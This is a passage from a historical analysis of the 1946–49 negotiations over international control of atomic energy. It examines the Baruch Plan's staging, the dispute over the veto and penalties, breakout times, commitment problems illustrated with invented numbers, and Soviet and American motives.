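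In the fourth section of their report, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants separated the steps that the plan itself required from those that governments could arrange as they liked. They called only control of raw materials an "essential prerequisite for all further progress". They left negotiators to decide the timing of nearly everything the United States would surrender: its uranium supplies, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its stocks of bomb material, the Los Alamos laboratory, and the bombs. Goldschmidt later described a fixed order that ended with the bombs, which goes further than the text.

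The survey came first because the Authority could not spot an illegal mine without knowing where the uranium was. But the Soviet Union would have had to reveal one of its most closely guarded secrets while the American plants kept running.

The consultants also reassured American readers that they had little to lose. They expected the monopoly to end anyway and the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Telling other countries the theory might shorten a rival's program by a year or so, or not at all. All the large plants would be in the United States during the transition, so if the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". In his covering letter, Acheson added that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some later stage,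 which he did not specify.

Baruch did not make the schedule any clearer. He left the stages to the Authority's charter and said only that the United States would yield control of its own activities "to the extent required by each stage". An American memorandum added that the charter should specify when atomic weapons would become illegal, but did not propose a time. Wu concludes that Baruch offered few if any immediate concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would have learned a good deal in the first stages while giving up very little, and could then have abandoned the process with almost no loss.

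Gromyko's proposal was biased the other way, because it required destroying the bombs within three months, before negotiations on control. According to Wu, the Soviet Union itself recognized that nothing guaranteed a second agreement. The Soviet Union could have let the negotiations fail once the bombs were gone.

### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice president, made the best-known American criticism of this order in a long letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. A note in the Truman Library (1946) shows that Truman had asked for it. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) asked Truman to consider how American actions looked from abroad, listing the continued production of bombs, the atomic tests at Bikini, the new long-range bombers and the search for air bases around the world.

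Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its progress in atomic research, and of its uranium and thorium. The United States wanted to see both immediately and then decide whether to go on playing, while keeping its own much stronger cards. Wallace also complained that the American plan had no date for sharing knowledge and no objective test of whether the Soviet Union had behaved well enough to receive it. He thought that Americans in the same position would have made a counterproposal for the record and worked on a bomb.

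Wallace recommended a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". According to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a press report from that September, he favoured seeking agreement even though the Soviet government might prefer to stall until it had caught up. The Commerce Department published Wallace's letter on 18 September because it seemed about to leak, and Truman demanded his resignation two days later. Wallace and Baruch continued their quarrel in the newspapers. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch called Wallace's reading of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion" on 2 October. Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse.

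Wallace was right that the survey came early and that the later steps had no dates. But Baruch could reasonably reply that the stages would be part of a charter the Soviet Union had to ratify, so it could refuse to sign until it was satisfied with the timetable. Even so, a timetable would not have stopped the United States from breaking its word after the survey. It would only have made it clear when this was happening.

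### The American case for disarming last

Bush wanted to give up the monopoly slowly. He argued that with most of the American army sent home and Soviet forces still large, giving it up in one step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger power.

Acheson saw the transition as a test. The organization would move on to the next phase once everyone was "playing pool" in the first, and would stop if a country showed bad faith. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union over other matters, any of which could wreck the plan before it was complete. He and Conant saw even the finished system mainly as a warning device. They wanted the United States to stay armed until the system worked, because a warning is useful only to a country that can respond to it.

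Groves and Bush both wanted clearly defined stages, but for different reasons. Groves wanted the public to see where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Bush thought a clear schedule would make the plan acceptable, perhaps because other countries would be more confident that the United States meant to give up its monopoly.

In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. In October Baruch asked in a speech why America alone should disarm for the sake of goodwill.

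Truman's comparison exaggerated what the United States would lose by destroying its bombs early. The arsenal was still very small, and the consultants believed much of the American advantage lay in the experience of running the plants, which the country would have kept. The Soviet convention would have banned new bombs, but if it collapsed, the United States could have resumed production well ahead of anyone else. The greater risk was that a ban without inspection would stop American production while Soviet work continued in secret.

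Some Americans suggested that the United States could at least stop making bombs during the talks. The physicist Richard Tolman analysed this idea in 1946. *Weekly document 14 Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture 1946* (2012) summarises his answer and describes him as politically conservative and usually in agreement with Groves. Tolman expected the Soviet side to reply that production was continuing in secret or that the Americans already had a large stockpile. The first complaint might at least have shown why inspection was necessary. An unverifiable halt would therefore have earned little trust, although the United States would have given up only a few bombs.

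### Attempts to close the gap

In 1947 the dispute about timing became a dispute about wording. The UNAEC's first report had called for the "disposal" of atomic bombs, which meant dismantling them and using their fuel for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring the "destruction" of finished and unfinished weapons. The amendment did not mention the fuel, though the Soviet Union agreed that nobody should destroy it. The American delegate said that control of the fuel was the real issue, since it was the dangerous part once the mechanism was gone. The Soviet delegate answered that he could not discuss control separately from destruction, and the commission failed to agree even on what "destruction" meant.

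The UNAEC majority said only that countries should eliminate their weapons at the stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everyone. Soviet delegates asked how they could be sure that the Americans would actually destroy their bombs. The majority wanted the commission to supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union would have disclosed its secrets and then waited for a commission that usually sided with the United States to decide when the Americans had to give up their weapons. In its third report, in 1948, the UNAEC repeated its 1946 passage on stages word for word and said that adding detail would be useless until countries agreed on the basic principles.

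That autumn the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the ban come first. It proposed two conventions, one banning atomic weapons and the other establishing control, which countries would sign and bring into force at the same time. It submitted a draft resolution to the UNAEC on 25 February 1949. According to United Nations records, the Soviet delegate Tsarapkin raised this draft again when the commission's permanent members met to look for common ground.

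This was a real concession, but it removed only the legal part of the gap. Even if both treaties took effect on the same day, destroying the bombs would have taken months, while the American consultants had expected their control system to take years to reach reasonably full operation. Even a simpler system of visits to declared plants would have needed staff, records and access before it could detect anything. The United States would therefore still have disarmed first unless the ban took effect in stages, as control did, and the two sides had failed to agree on such stages since 1946.

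Another possible compromise was a treaty with quotas on how much atomic material and plant capacity each country or region could have, in line with the consultants' idea of a strategic balance. No country would have been far ahead, so none would have gained much if the treaty collapsed. Gromyko had seemed interested in 1947, but a November 1948 draft directive to the Soviet delegation, among the papers described by the Wilson Center, stated that quotas were not useful without a prohibition of atomic weapons. It contrasted this with the British and American view, and the debate on quotas was back at the question of who went first.

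### Why a sincere promise was not enough

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, the inability to make a promise believable when one will later gain by breaking it. James Fearon made it one of his main explanations for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it because no higher authority can enforce it and at least one side would later do better by breaking it.

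Fearon pointed out that this is especially likely when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. A state that gives up strategically important land is weaker in the next round of talks. His example was Finland, which in 1939 refused Stalin's demands for territory partly because it feared that he would use his gains to demand more. Similarly, having Soviet uranium data would have put the Americans in a better position to attack, to race, or to ask for further concessions.

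In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power. If one side is about to become much stronger, it cannot convincingly promise to be generous afterwards, and the other side may prefer to act before the shift. The bargain fails when the shift is larger than what the two sides would save by keeping the peace. Powell also argued that an object nobody can divide need not cause a war, because two states could draw lots for it if each trusted the other to accept the result.

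The same reasoning applies to a treaty on technology, and would apply to the first holder of brain emulation if it offered to transfer the technology in stages. The holder can sign the agreement intending to keep it, but the rival still has to ask what the holder will want to do after the first stage.

### A staged exchange in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monopoly is worth 10 to its holder and a completed agreement is worth 12 to it in total. The agreement begins with a survey that reveals the rival's secrets, which are worth 4 to the holder.

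The holder signs sincerely, because completing the agreement is worth 12 to it and having no agreement is worth 10. After the survey, though, it has the rival's secrets and still has its monopoly, which is worth 14, so it gains by stopping there. The rival can work this out in advance and refuses to let the surveyors in, so the agreement fails even though both sides would have preferred it to no agreement.

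Suppose they divide the exchange into four rounds. In each round the rival reveals a quarter of its secrets, worth 1 to the holder, and the holder then gives up a quarter of its monopoly, worth 2.5. The table shows what the holder would have if it took the secrets in a given round and then gave up nothing more. In the middle column the monopoly loses value evenly, while in the right-hand column it keeps its full value until the holder gives up the last piece.

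| Holder stops in | Monopoly shrinks evenly | Monopoly lasts until the final piece |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Round 2 | 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Round 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Round 4 | 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Never (agreement completed) | 12 | 12 |

If the monopoly shrinks evenly, the holder always does better by continuing. The rival never risks more than a quarter of its secrets at a time. Suppose the rival loses 4 by revealing all of them and gains 6 from the end of the monopoly. It then loses 1 and gains 1.5 in each completed round, so it also has a reason to continue.

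The number of rounds needed depends on how much the holder gains from the agreement. Completing it is worth 2 more than keeping the monopoly, so the first instalment of secrets must be worth less than 2. Three rounds would be enough, but with two, the first instalment would be worth exactly 2 and the holder would do equally well by stopping. This is close to Powell's condition that no single step may shift the balance by more than the agreement is worth.

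The holder also takes a risk. If the rival walked away after two rounds, the holder would be left with half its monopoly and half the secrets, worth 5 + 2 = 7, compared with the 10 it started with. It has to believe that the rival wants to finish, which Acheson hoped the early phases would reveal.

Exchanging concessions in small steps fails if the last step cannot be divided. A country with the world's only three bombs still has a monopoly, much as it would with thirty. In the right-hand column, the holder's first three handovers barely weaken it and barely help the rival. By round 3, the holder does better by stopping, so the rival will not reveal its third instalment. Without that instalment the final handover never happens, and the rival would gain nothing from revealing its first two, so it refuses to begin.

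Reversing the order of the final steps would only shift the risk to the holder. If the holder gave up its last bomb before the rival's last disclosure, it would have nothing left to withhold, and the rival could keep its remaining secrets and build a bomb. They could avoid this by taking both final steps at the same moment, but only if each could act almost instantly and check that the other had done the same.

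In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could have carried out much of the exchange in stages. Surveyors could have gone region by region, laboratories could have opened one at a time, and the United States could have transferred its plants separately. The two governments could not have divided American know-how this way, because the United States would still have had it after teaching it to others. The plants would also have remained on American soil until the Authority built others elsewhere.

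The consultants' idea of a strategic balance suggests a partial solution. Suppose the Authority had built plants in the Soviet Union early enough to reduce the value of the American monopoly from 10 to 7. Even if the whole survey then took place at once, the United States would have had only 7 + 4 = 11 if it stopped afterwards, so it would have preferred to complete the agreement for 12. But if the Soviet Union had seized the plants and refused the survey, the United States would have been left with 7. American officials wanted to be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point, and early plants in the Soviet Union would have meant giving up part of that protection.

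## Did the quarrel over the veto and punishment matter?

The stages were meant to protect each side while a treaty came into force. After that, a country could still throw out the Atomic Development Authority's staff and start making bombs. The American consultants did not say how to punish a country that did so. Baruch wanted punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the Soviet Union refused. His demand probably hurt the talks more than it could have helped a treaty, because it gave Gromyko a respectable reason to say no, and the chance of punishing a great power depended mostly on who would be willing to fight it and how soon.

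### Why the consultants left punishment out

Tact towards the Soviet Union was one reason for the silence, but Wu gives a more practical one. Conant had told the consultants at the start that sanctions were the Security Council's business, and one of them thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to write about such a political subject. The consultants did discuss what would follow a violation and expected a war, but they left open who would start it and who would run it.

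They planned no international stockpile of atomic bombs, so this war would have been fought with conventional weapons. During the drafting, one member of the group imagined the ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, sending soldiers to remove the Authority's staff from a plant and seize its denatured fuel. Even with good scientists, he needs about a year to make a bomb. The other member countries ask what has happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer and go to war, bombing the plant first from the air.

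The men behind the report all opposed adding penalties when they met Baruch's team, apparently because they thought penalties were politically unworkable at the time. Baruch's people complained that the plan was only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, and he and Acheson answered that nobody could have absolute security.

### Why Baruch insisted

Baruch thought a warning was worth very little and that the American people should know this. He put the warning time at three months to a year, while the consultants had estimated about a year, and he expected new technology to shorten it. Wu could not establish where Baruch's figure came from. With so little time, Baruch thought a debate that one member could block would be fatal. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the UNAEC. According to Atomic Archive, he wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties.

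Baruch also had less technical motives. He had first hoped to propose disarmament in all weapons, but Byrnes refused and a senator told him to "stick to his knitting". Wu speculates that tough penalties may have made up for the loss of the larger plan. Mistrust of the Soviet Union is a better-supported explanation. It had used its veto often in the UN's first months, and American officials expected that any violator would be the Soviet Union or one of its allies. Baruch was also confident of his bargaining position. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes him as believing that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

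American military leaders were less sure. When Baruch asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about the plan, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them, while General Spaatz liked the idea. Their answers had no effect on policy, and Truman approved both the penalties and the exemption from the veto.

The exemption reversed an American position that was barely a year old. While the great powers were negotiating the UN Charter, American experts had looked for a way to let the Security Council override at least one permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let anyone order American troops into a future war without its consent, and it knew Congress would not either. Baruch was now asking the Soviet Union to accept a risk that his own government had refused.

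The Americans defended the change in a memorandum. They argued that countries would accept the exception freely by signing the treaty. They also said that the Authority would handle routine administration itself, and that the Council would treat lesser offences as procedural matters, which no member could veto anyway.

### What the Soviet Union stood to lose

Gromyko told the UNAEC in July 1946 that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whose history of the talks Wu relies on, thought the Soviets saw the proposal as an attack on the whole basis of the postwar settlement. The proposal left the Charter legally unchanged, but politically it removed the only protection the Soviet Union had, since it expected to lose almost every vote.

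The lopsided votes in the UNAEC and the Security Council support this. Under majority rule, the Soviet Union could not have blocked a vote to punish it, and the United States would rarely have faced one.

Baruch's list of offences made this more dangerous because, as Wu finds, it covered virtually every possible breach of the control system. If a Soviet official had turned surveyors away from a closed region, a mostly pro-American majority would have decided whether this was wilful interference and whether to respond with war. The memorandum also suggested that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, to include some steps leading up to an atomic attack. Depending on the wording, building a forbidden plant could have given the United States a lawful reason to use force.

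The start of the Korean War gives this fear some support. When Soviet-backed North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council, so he was not there to veto its recommendation that UN members give South Korea armed help.

### Was the veto beside the point?

Acheson, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace all objected that the veto was irrelevant. A veto could stop the Security Council from acting, but if a country broke the treaty, the others would still be free to respond as they thought necessary, including by going to war. The American memorandum partly conceded this when it cited Article 51, which lets countries defend themselves without a Security Council vote.

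The Korean War only partly supports the objection that the veto did not matter. Truman ordered American air and naval forces into action before the Security Council recommended armed help. But fifteen other countries eventually sent combat troops, and the Council's recommendation made it easier for them to do so. A lawful majority could therefore bring in allies and give a war legal cover, which made it worth something to Baruch and gave the Soviet Union reason to fear it.

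A majority vote could not make a country fight. The United States had refused in 1945 to let others order its troops into war, and other governments were unlikely to be more willing if the enemy was the Soviet Union. Even without the veto, Baruch's "immediate and certain" punishment would have depended on countries choosing to fight.

In 1947 a Soviet amendment offered a chance to set the veto issue aside. It proposed that the control body should take decisions "in appropriate cases, by the majority vote". Bechhoefer thought the other delegates should have asked which cases were appropriate. That would have moved the argument from the veto to the powers of the control commission, a much less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch's rigidity, but Baruch had resigned in January, before Gromyko put forward the Soviet amendments, so Baruch's successors were responsible for the failure.

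Bechhoefer concluded that Baruch's stance let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". The Soviets could defend the UN Charter in public and say less about foreigners in their mines. A concession on the veto would have taken away that argument, but it probably would not have produced a treaty. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet diplomat Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides in 1946 that his government wanted freedom from any outside interference or control.

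### A balance of plants

Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority's charter to lay down a strategic balance of plants and stockpiles, and they relied on that balance for protection against a violator. They did not believe that the Authority could defend a plant against the country around it, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. But if one country seized the plants on its territory, others could take over similar plants on theirs.

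This would have worked without a vote, and even if the United Nations had collapsed. The consultants also wanted to keep stocks of bomb material small and, where possible, to store them in a form unsuitable for bombs, so that anyone who seized them would need to do more work before making a bomb.

The arrangement had drawbacks. Most countries would have had no large plant and would have depended on a neighbour that had one. A host country would have needed its own engineers to run a plant after the Authority's international staff left. Every host would also have been closer to a bomb than before the treaty, because it could have used its plants to commit a violation as well as to answer one.

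### How long would a breakout have taken?

Breakout means leaving or cheating on an agreement and racing to build a weapon before others can respond. The planners' estimates of how long this would take varied with the violator's starting point.

| Starting point | Time needed | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing the Authority's production plants | About a year to enough bombs to be a serious threat | The consultants |
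| The same warning period | Three months to a year, and shrinking | Baruch |
| Diverting denatured fuel from one power reactor | Two or three years to a small number of bombs | The consultants |
| Building up from industry and raw materials alone | Five years, or perhaps four with the first American disclosures | Acheson's committee, which doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could do it so fast |

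The third estimate relied on denaturing, which did not work as the consultants hoped. Without that obstacle, a violator would still have had to shut down the reactor, remove radioactive waste from the fuel and build a weapons plant, but would have skipped a separation step that the consultants considered a major undertaking.

A warning is long enough only if others can notice the violation, decide what to do and act in less time than the violator needs. Suppose, hypothetically, that they notice an open seizure at once, take one month to decide and need five months to assemble an army and reach the plant. They would arrive six months early if the violator needs twelve months, but three months late if it needs only three.

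Abolishing the veto could have shortened only the month spent deciding. On Baruch's most pessimistic estimate, the other countries would still have been two months late even if they had decided instantly. Abolishing it would have helped most if forces had been standing ready. If the other countries had needed only one month to launch an attack, they would have had two months to decide, and a blocked debate could have used up that time.

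The balance of plants is less sensitive to how long a bomb takes to build. If the other countries take over their own plants after the same month of deciding, and work as fast as the violator, they get their bombs one month after it does. That gap is the time they take to notice and decide, and it is the same whether a bomb takes three months or twelve. Secrecy would weaken both defences. If the others noticed only after eight months, their army would arrive two months too late to stop a violator that needed twelve months to build a bomb, and their own bombs would come nine months after the violator's.

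A one-month gap could still matter, since the violator might use its bombs before anyone else had any. The result would also be the arms race the treaty was supposed to prevent, with every country that hosted a plant taking part.

### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took up this problem while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He published "After Detection—What?" in January 1961. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that people often quote the title as if it were rhetorical, usually to dismiss arms control, although Iklé tried to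 answer it.

Iklé expected a violator to plan for other countries' response as carefully as for the inspectors, and to look for ways to discourage, avoid or absorb that response. He had little faith in world opinion, because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious government but would do less against an adventurous one. The injured country might also let the matter drop if punishing the violation would endanger a policy it cared about more.

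He divided military responses into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have had without the treaty. They deter poorly because a cheat gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off than before if caught. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures go further, with new military spending and an end to negotiated restraint, so the violator may end up worse off than before it cheated.

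The consultants' balance of plants was a restorative measure. If one country seized its plants and the others followed, each would have been roughly where it would have been without a treaty. Baruch was right that this is a weak deterrent, and his penalties were meant as punitive measures. But Iklé thought such penalties worked only if the injured countries were visibly ready for a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race. A rule about voting does not make countries ready to do that.

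Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection shows how much depends on punishment. A potential cheat compares what it expects to gain with the rewards it would lose if others found out and responded. Suppose cheating would bring a gain of 6 and the rewards are worth 10. If detection is certain and others always respond, the potential cheat would lose 10, so it stays honest. If others respond only half the time, its expected loss is 5, so it cheats even though it knows that the inspectors will catch it. Better inspection cannot help, because detection is already certain. To deter cheating, others would have to respond more than 60% of the time.

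Governments also have to agree that a violation has happened. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. Roberts writes that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to prove it, which led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator.

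### North Korea

In North Korea, inspectors found a violation and enforcement still failed. In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to see two suspicious sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May asked the country to reconsider and imposed no penalty.

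China had a veto and opposed sanctions, as Baruch might have predicted. But the United States also considered bombing the North Korean reactor in 1994, and it could have done so without the Council's permission. The prospect of a ruinous war in Korea was a strong reason not to attack, so majority voting in the Council would not have removed the main obstacle. Other treaty members had little reason to press the matter. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries took only a limited political interest because North Korean cheating did not threaten them.

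Pressure did have some effect on North Korea. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in getting North Korea to accept the terms Washington wanted. Under an agreement of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement broke down in 2002, North Korea left the treaty the next year, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, more than thirteen years after it had received the inspectors' report.

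## Would Truman or Stalin have accepted any version of the plan?

Probably neither leader would have accepted any version of the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, and nothing in the Soviet documents published since then suggests that he would have stopped it for a treaty. Truman was prepared to give up the monopoly at the end of a long process, but his government counted on the bomb to offset the Soviet army, and many of its officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years. Historians still disagree about whether a better or earlier American offer could have changed the result.

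### Stalin's bomb project

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government set up a Special Committee under Stalin's security chief, Lavrentii Beria, to run its atomic work. According to a history of the project published by the Wilson Center, the committee had practically unlimited authority and answered directly to Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe cite an estimate by the historian Vladislav Zubok that the Soviet program cost more in absolute terms than the American one, although the war had left the Soviet Union much poorer.

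The first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Eve 1946, six days before the UNAEC voted on the Baruch Plan. Goldschmidt recalls that the commission's diplomats and scientists knew nothing about it. The Soviet project aimed to match the American pace of less than three years from first reactor to first explosion, and did.

The Soviet Union was building a bomb while proposing to ban bombs, but that does not prove bad faith. The United States was also making bombs while it offered to give them up, and Stalin may have wanted his own project as insurance in case the talks failed. However, the Soviet proposal of June 1946 suited the project very well, since it would have removed the American bombs without sending inspectors to interrupt Soviet work.

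The talks were also useful to Stalin as a source of information. His scientists were copying the American method, and in 1946 they were struggling to build their first reactor and separate uranium on a large scale. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Stalin understood "scientific exchange" to mean getting information out of the United States.

### The cables of autumn 1946

In the autumn of 1946, while Stalin was in Sochi and Molotov was in New York for the UN General Assembly, they exchanged cables in cipher, with Stalin using the cover name Druzhkov. The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained a set of these cables from Stalin's files, and the Wilson Center published them in 2020 with an introduction by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb.

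On 27 October Molotov asked Stalin to approve a resolution calling for general arms reductions, with a ban on atomic weapons as the "top priority task". The text, in *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), did not mention inspection. Two weeks earlier, Skobeltsyn had complained in writing of the delegation's "passive defense". He also distrusted the proposed agency, and Zaidi and Dafoe quote him as expecting that any such body would "in reality, probably" be American.

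Molotov gave his speech two days later. American officials had expected a mild speech because he had sounded conciliatory when he arrived. Instead he called the Baruch Plan a way of preserving the American monopoly, attacked Baruch personally, and warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" might turn up on the other side.

American criticism then led Molotov to propose his fifth point, on permanent inspection. In *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), he noted that the Soviet Union would have to offer more specific proposals if the point passed. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, thought it better still to attach the American proposal on inspection to the Soviet resolution, so that the whole could pass as a "Russian-American proposal". He also argued that control of ordinary arms cuts should be temporary because it was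 "not to our advantage" once states had made the cuts.

Molotov accordingly drafted a temporary commission for arms cuts and a permanent one for the atomic ban. He then suggested dropping the words that made the first commission temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticize. *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Cde. Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946) carries Stalin's handwritten reply, "I agree". A week later Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, accepted an American draft on arms reduction as a basis. He advised Molotov not to add a deadline for reporting on armed forces, because the other side would see through it. On 14 December a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a resolution with most of Molotov's wording.

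The two men followed the talks closely and adjusted their position when the Americans scored a point. But in these cables they never discussed what would happen to the Soviet bomb project, or what Stalin might want in return for ending it. They were drafting resolutions for a public debate, and their messages might have looked much the same whether or not Stalin was open to a deal.

Holloway argues that Stalin wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticize the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative, whether or not he thought an agreement was possible. This interpretation fits the crash program and the attention to appearances in the cables, but it is an inference from what Stalin did.

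Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), written for the Soviet delegation that November, comes closer to private Soviet reasoning. It told the delegates to treat talks on quotas as exploratory and use them to find out what other governments wanted. It warned that quotas would give the Americans and British an excuse to demand a control body, which they would turn into "a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR".

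Someone added by hand that this would happen as long as there was no ban and the Americans and British had "a large quantity of atomic bombs". Read literally, the addition would allow a control body after a ban. The phrase also overstated the American arsenal, if Zaidi and Dafoe's figures of 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948 are right. The United States kept these numbers secret to preserve its leverage, so Soviet officials had to guess.

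About forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". His son Anatolii published the remarks in 2009. Gromyko was speaking with hindsight, and he had been a diplomat in New York when Stalin made the decisions. But his remark makes the proposals he defended in 1946 look insincere, and he had no obvious reason to discredit them. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If that was Stalin's main reason for refusing to give up his own bomb, he might have acted differently had he believed the American offer.

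### How long Americans thought the monopoly would last

In September 1944, Bush and Conant estimated that the monopoly would end by 1948, which was about a year too early. Goldschmidt writes that most scientific experts expected a Soviet bomb within three to six years, but governments disbelieved the forecasts or forgot them. Even many scientists lost track of how much time had passed and kept assuming that a Soviet test was several years away.

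General Groves thought the Soviet Union was much further behind. In the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948, he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He also believed the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use it quickly. Many in the government shared his view. A joke in wartime Washington held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Pincher, an American war plan of the time, assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

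This confidence led many policymakers to oppose a program to detect Soviet tests. Groves also supported releasing the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project published days after Hiroshima, partly because he thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

Expecting a long monopoly also made sharing it look like a bad bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monopoly is worth 1 to the United States for each year it lasts and a completed agreement is worth 5. In 1946, an official who expected the monopoly to last until 1956 would value it at 10 and reject the agreement, while one who trusted Bush and Conant and expected it to end in 1948 would value it at 2 and accept. The monopoly lasted until 1949, so it was worth 3, and by these numbers accepting would have been right.

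The example leaves out the harm from the arms race that would follow the monopoly. Including it would make an agreement more attractive. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that American officials often left it out too, since most of them looked no more than a decade or so ahead and were sure they could win a race. Some physicists, notably Edward Teller, were already telling them that a hydrogen bomb was possible and would be far more powerful than the atomic bomb.

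### What Washington would have had to give up

The strongest American reason for keeping the bomb was the size of the Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Red Army shrank from about 500 divisions to 175 after the war, but the remaining divisions had more firepower and moved faster. The Western allies had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain. In November 1945, American military intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have a "great preponderance in numbers of men" in any war in Europe or mainland Asia.

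Better control of atomic weapons would not have satisfied everyone in Washington. Groves argued that the United States could give up the bomb only when some authority could enforce a ban on war itself, and he did not expect that to happen. Even an atomic treaty that worked perfectly would have left the Soviet Union with the larger army.

An agreement that also covered armies might have addressed this problem, and Molotov's resolution on general arms reduction was something of an opening for one. Shils writes that the American delegation saw the resolution mainly as a trap, fearing that the Soviet Union would tie atomic control to slow talks on conventional weapons and that a proposed census of armaments would expose the American stockpile. Baruch pressed for a quick vote in the UNAEC partly to prevent this. Stalin also wanted inspection of armies to end after the cuts, which would have made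 it hard to know whether he was rebuilding his own.

Truman had also given the negotiations to Baruch, who had limited interest in compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch and his team as "cynical realists" who would accept only a deal that required no substantial sacrifice from the United States, and who turned against international control altogether when they could not get one. Truman let Baruch make policy as well as present it. This undercut the State Department and the government's own atomic experts, and Truman soon regretted it.

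Congress was meanwhile fighting over who should control atomic energy at home. Liberals generally wanted civilian control and supported international control, while conservatives generally preferred military control and opposed international control. Bernstein, a historian of American atomic policy quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that American scientists spent far more energy in 1946 on winning civilian control than on analysing the plans for international control. Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. Goldschmidt writes that it cut the United States off from the rest of the world in atomic matters. Even Britain, a partner in the wartime project, lost its access and decided in January 1947 to develop its own bomb in secret.

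It is hard to say whether Truman's government would have honoured its own plan. Shils thought that the White House, the State Department and most politically interested Americans sincerely favoured effective control when the talks began, but might have withdrawn once they saw what it involved. By 1948 he doubted that Americans trusted the Soviet Union enough to accept their own plan even if the Soviet Union agreed to it. Zaidi and Dafoe are harsher, writing that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda.

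If the Soviet Union had accepted the plan in 1946, Truman would probably have signed, because refusing would have been awkward and the early stages would have required the United States to give up little. The difficult decision, handing over the last bombs, would have come years later and might have fallen to another president.

### Was failure inevitable?

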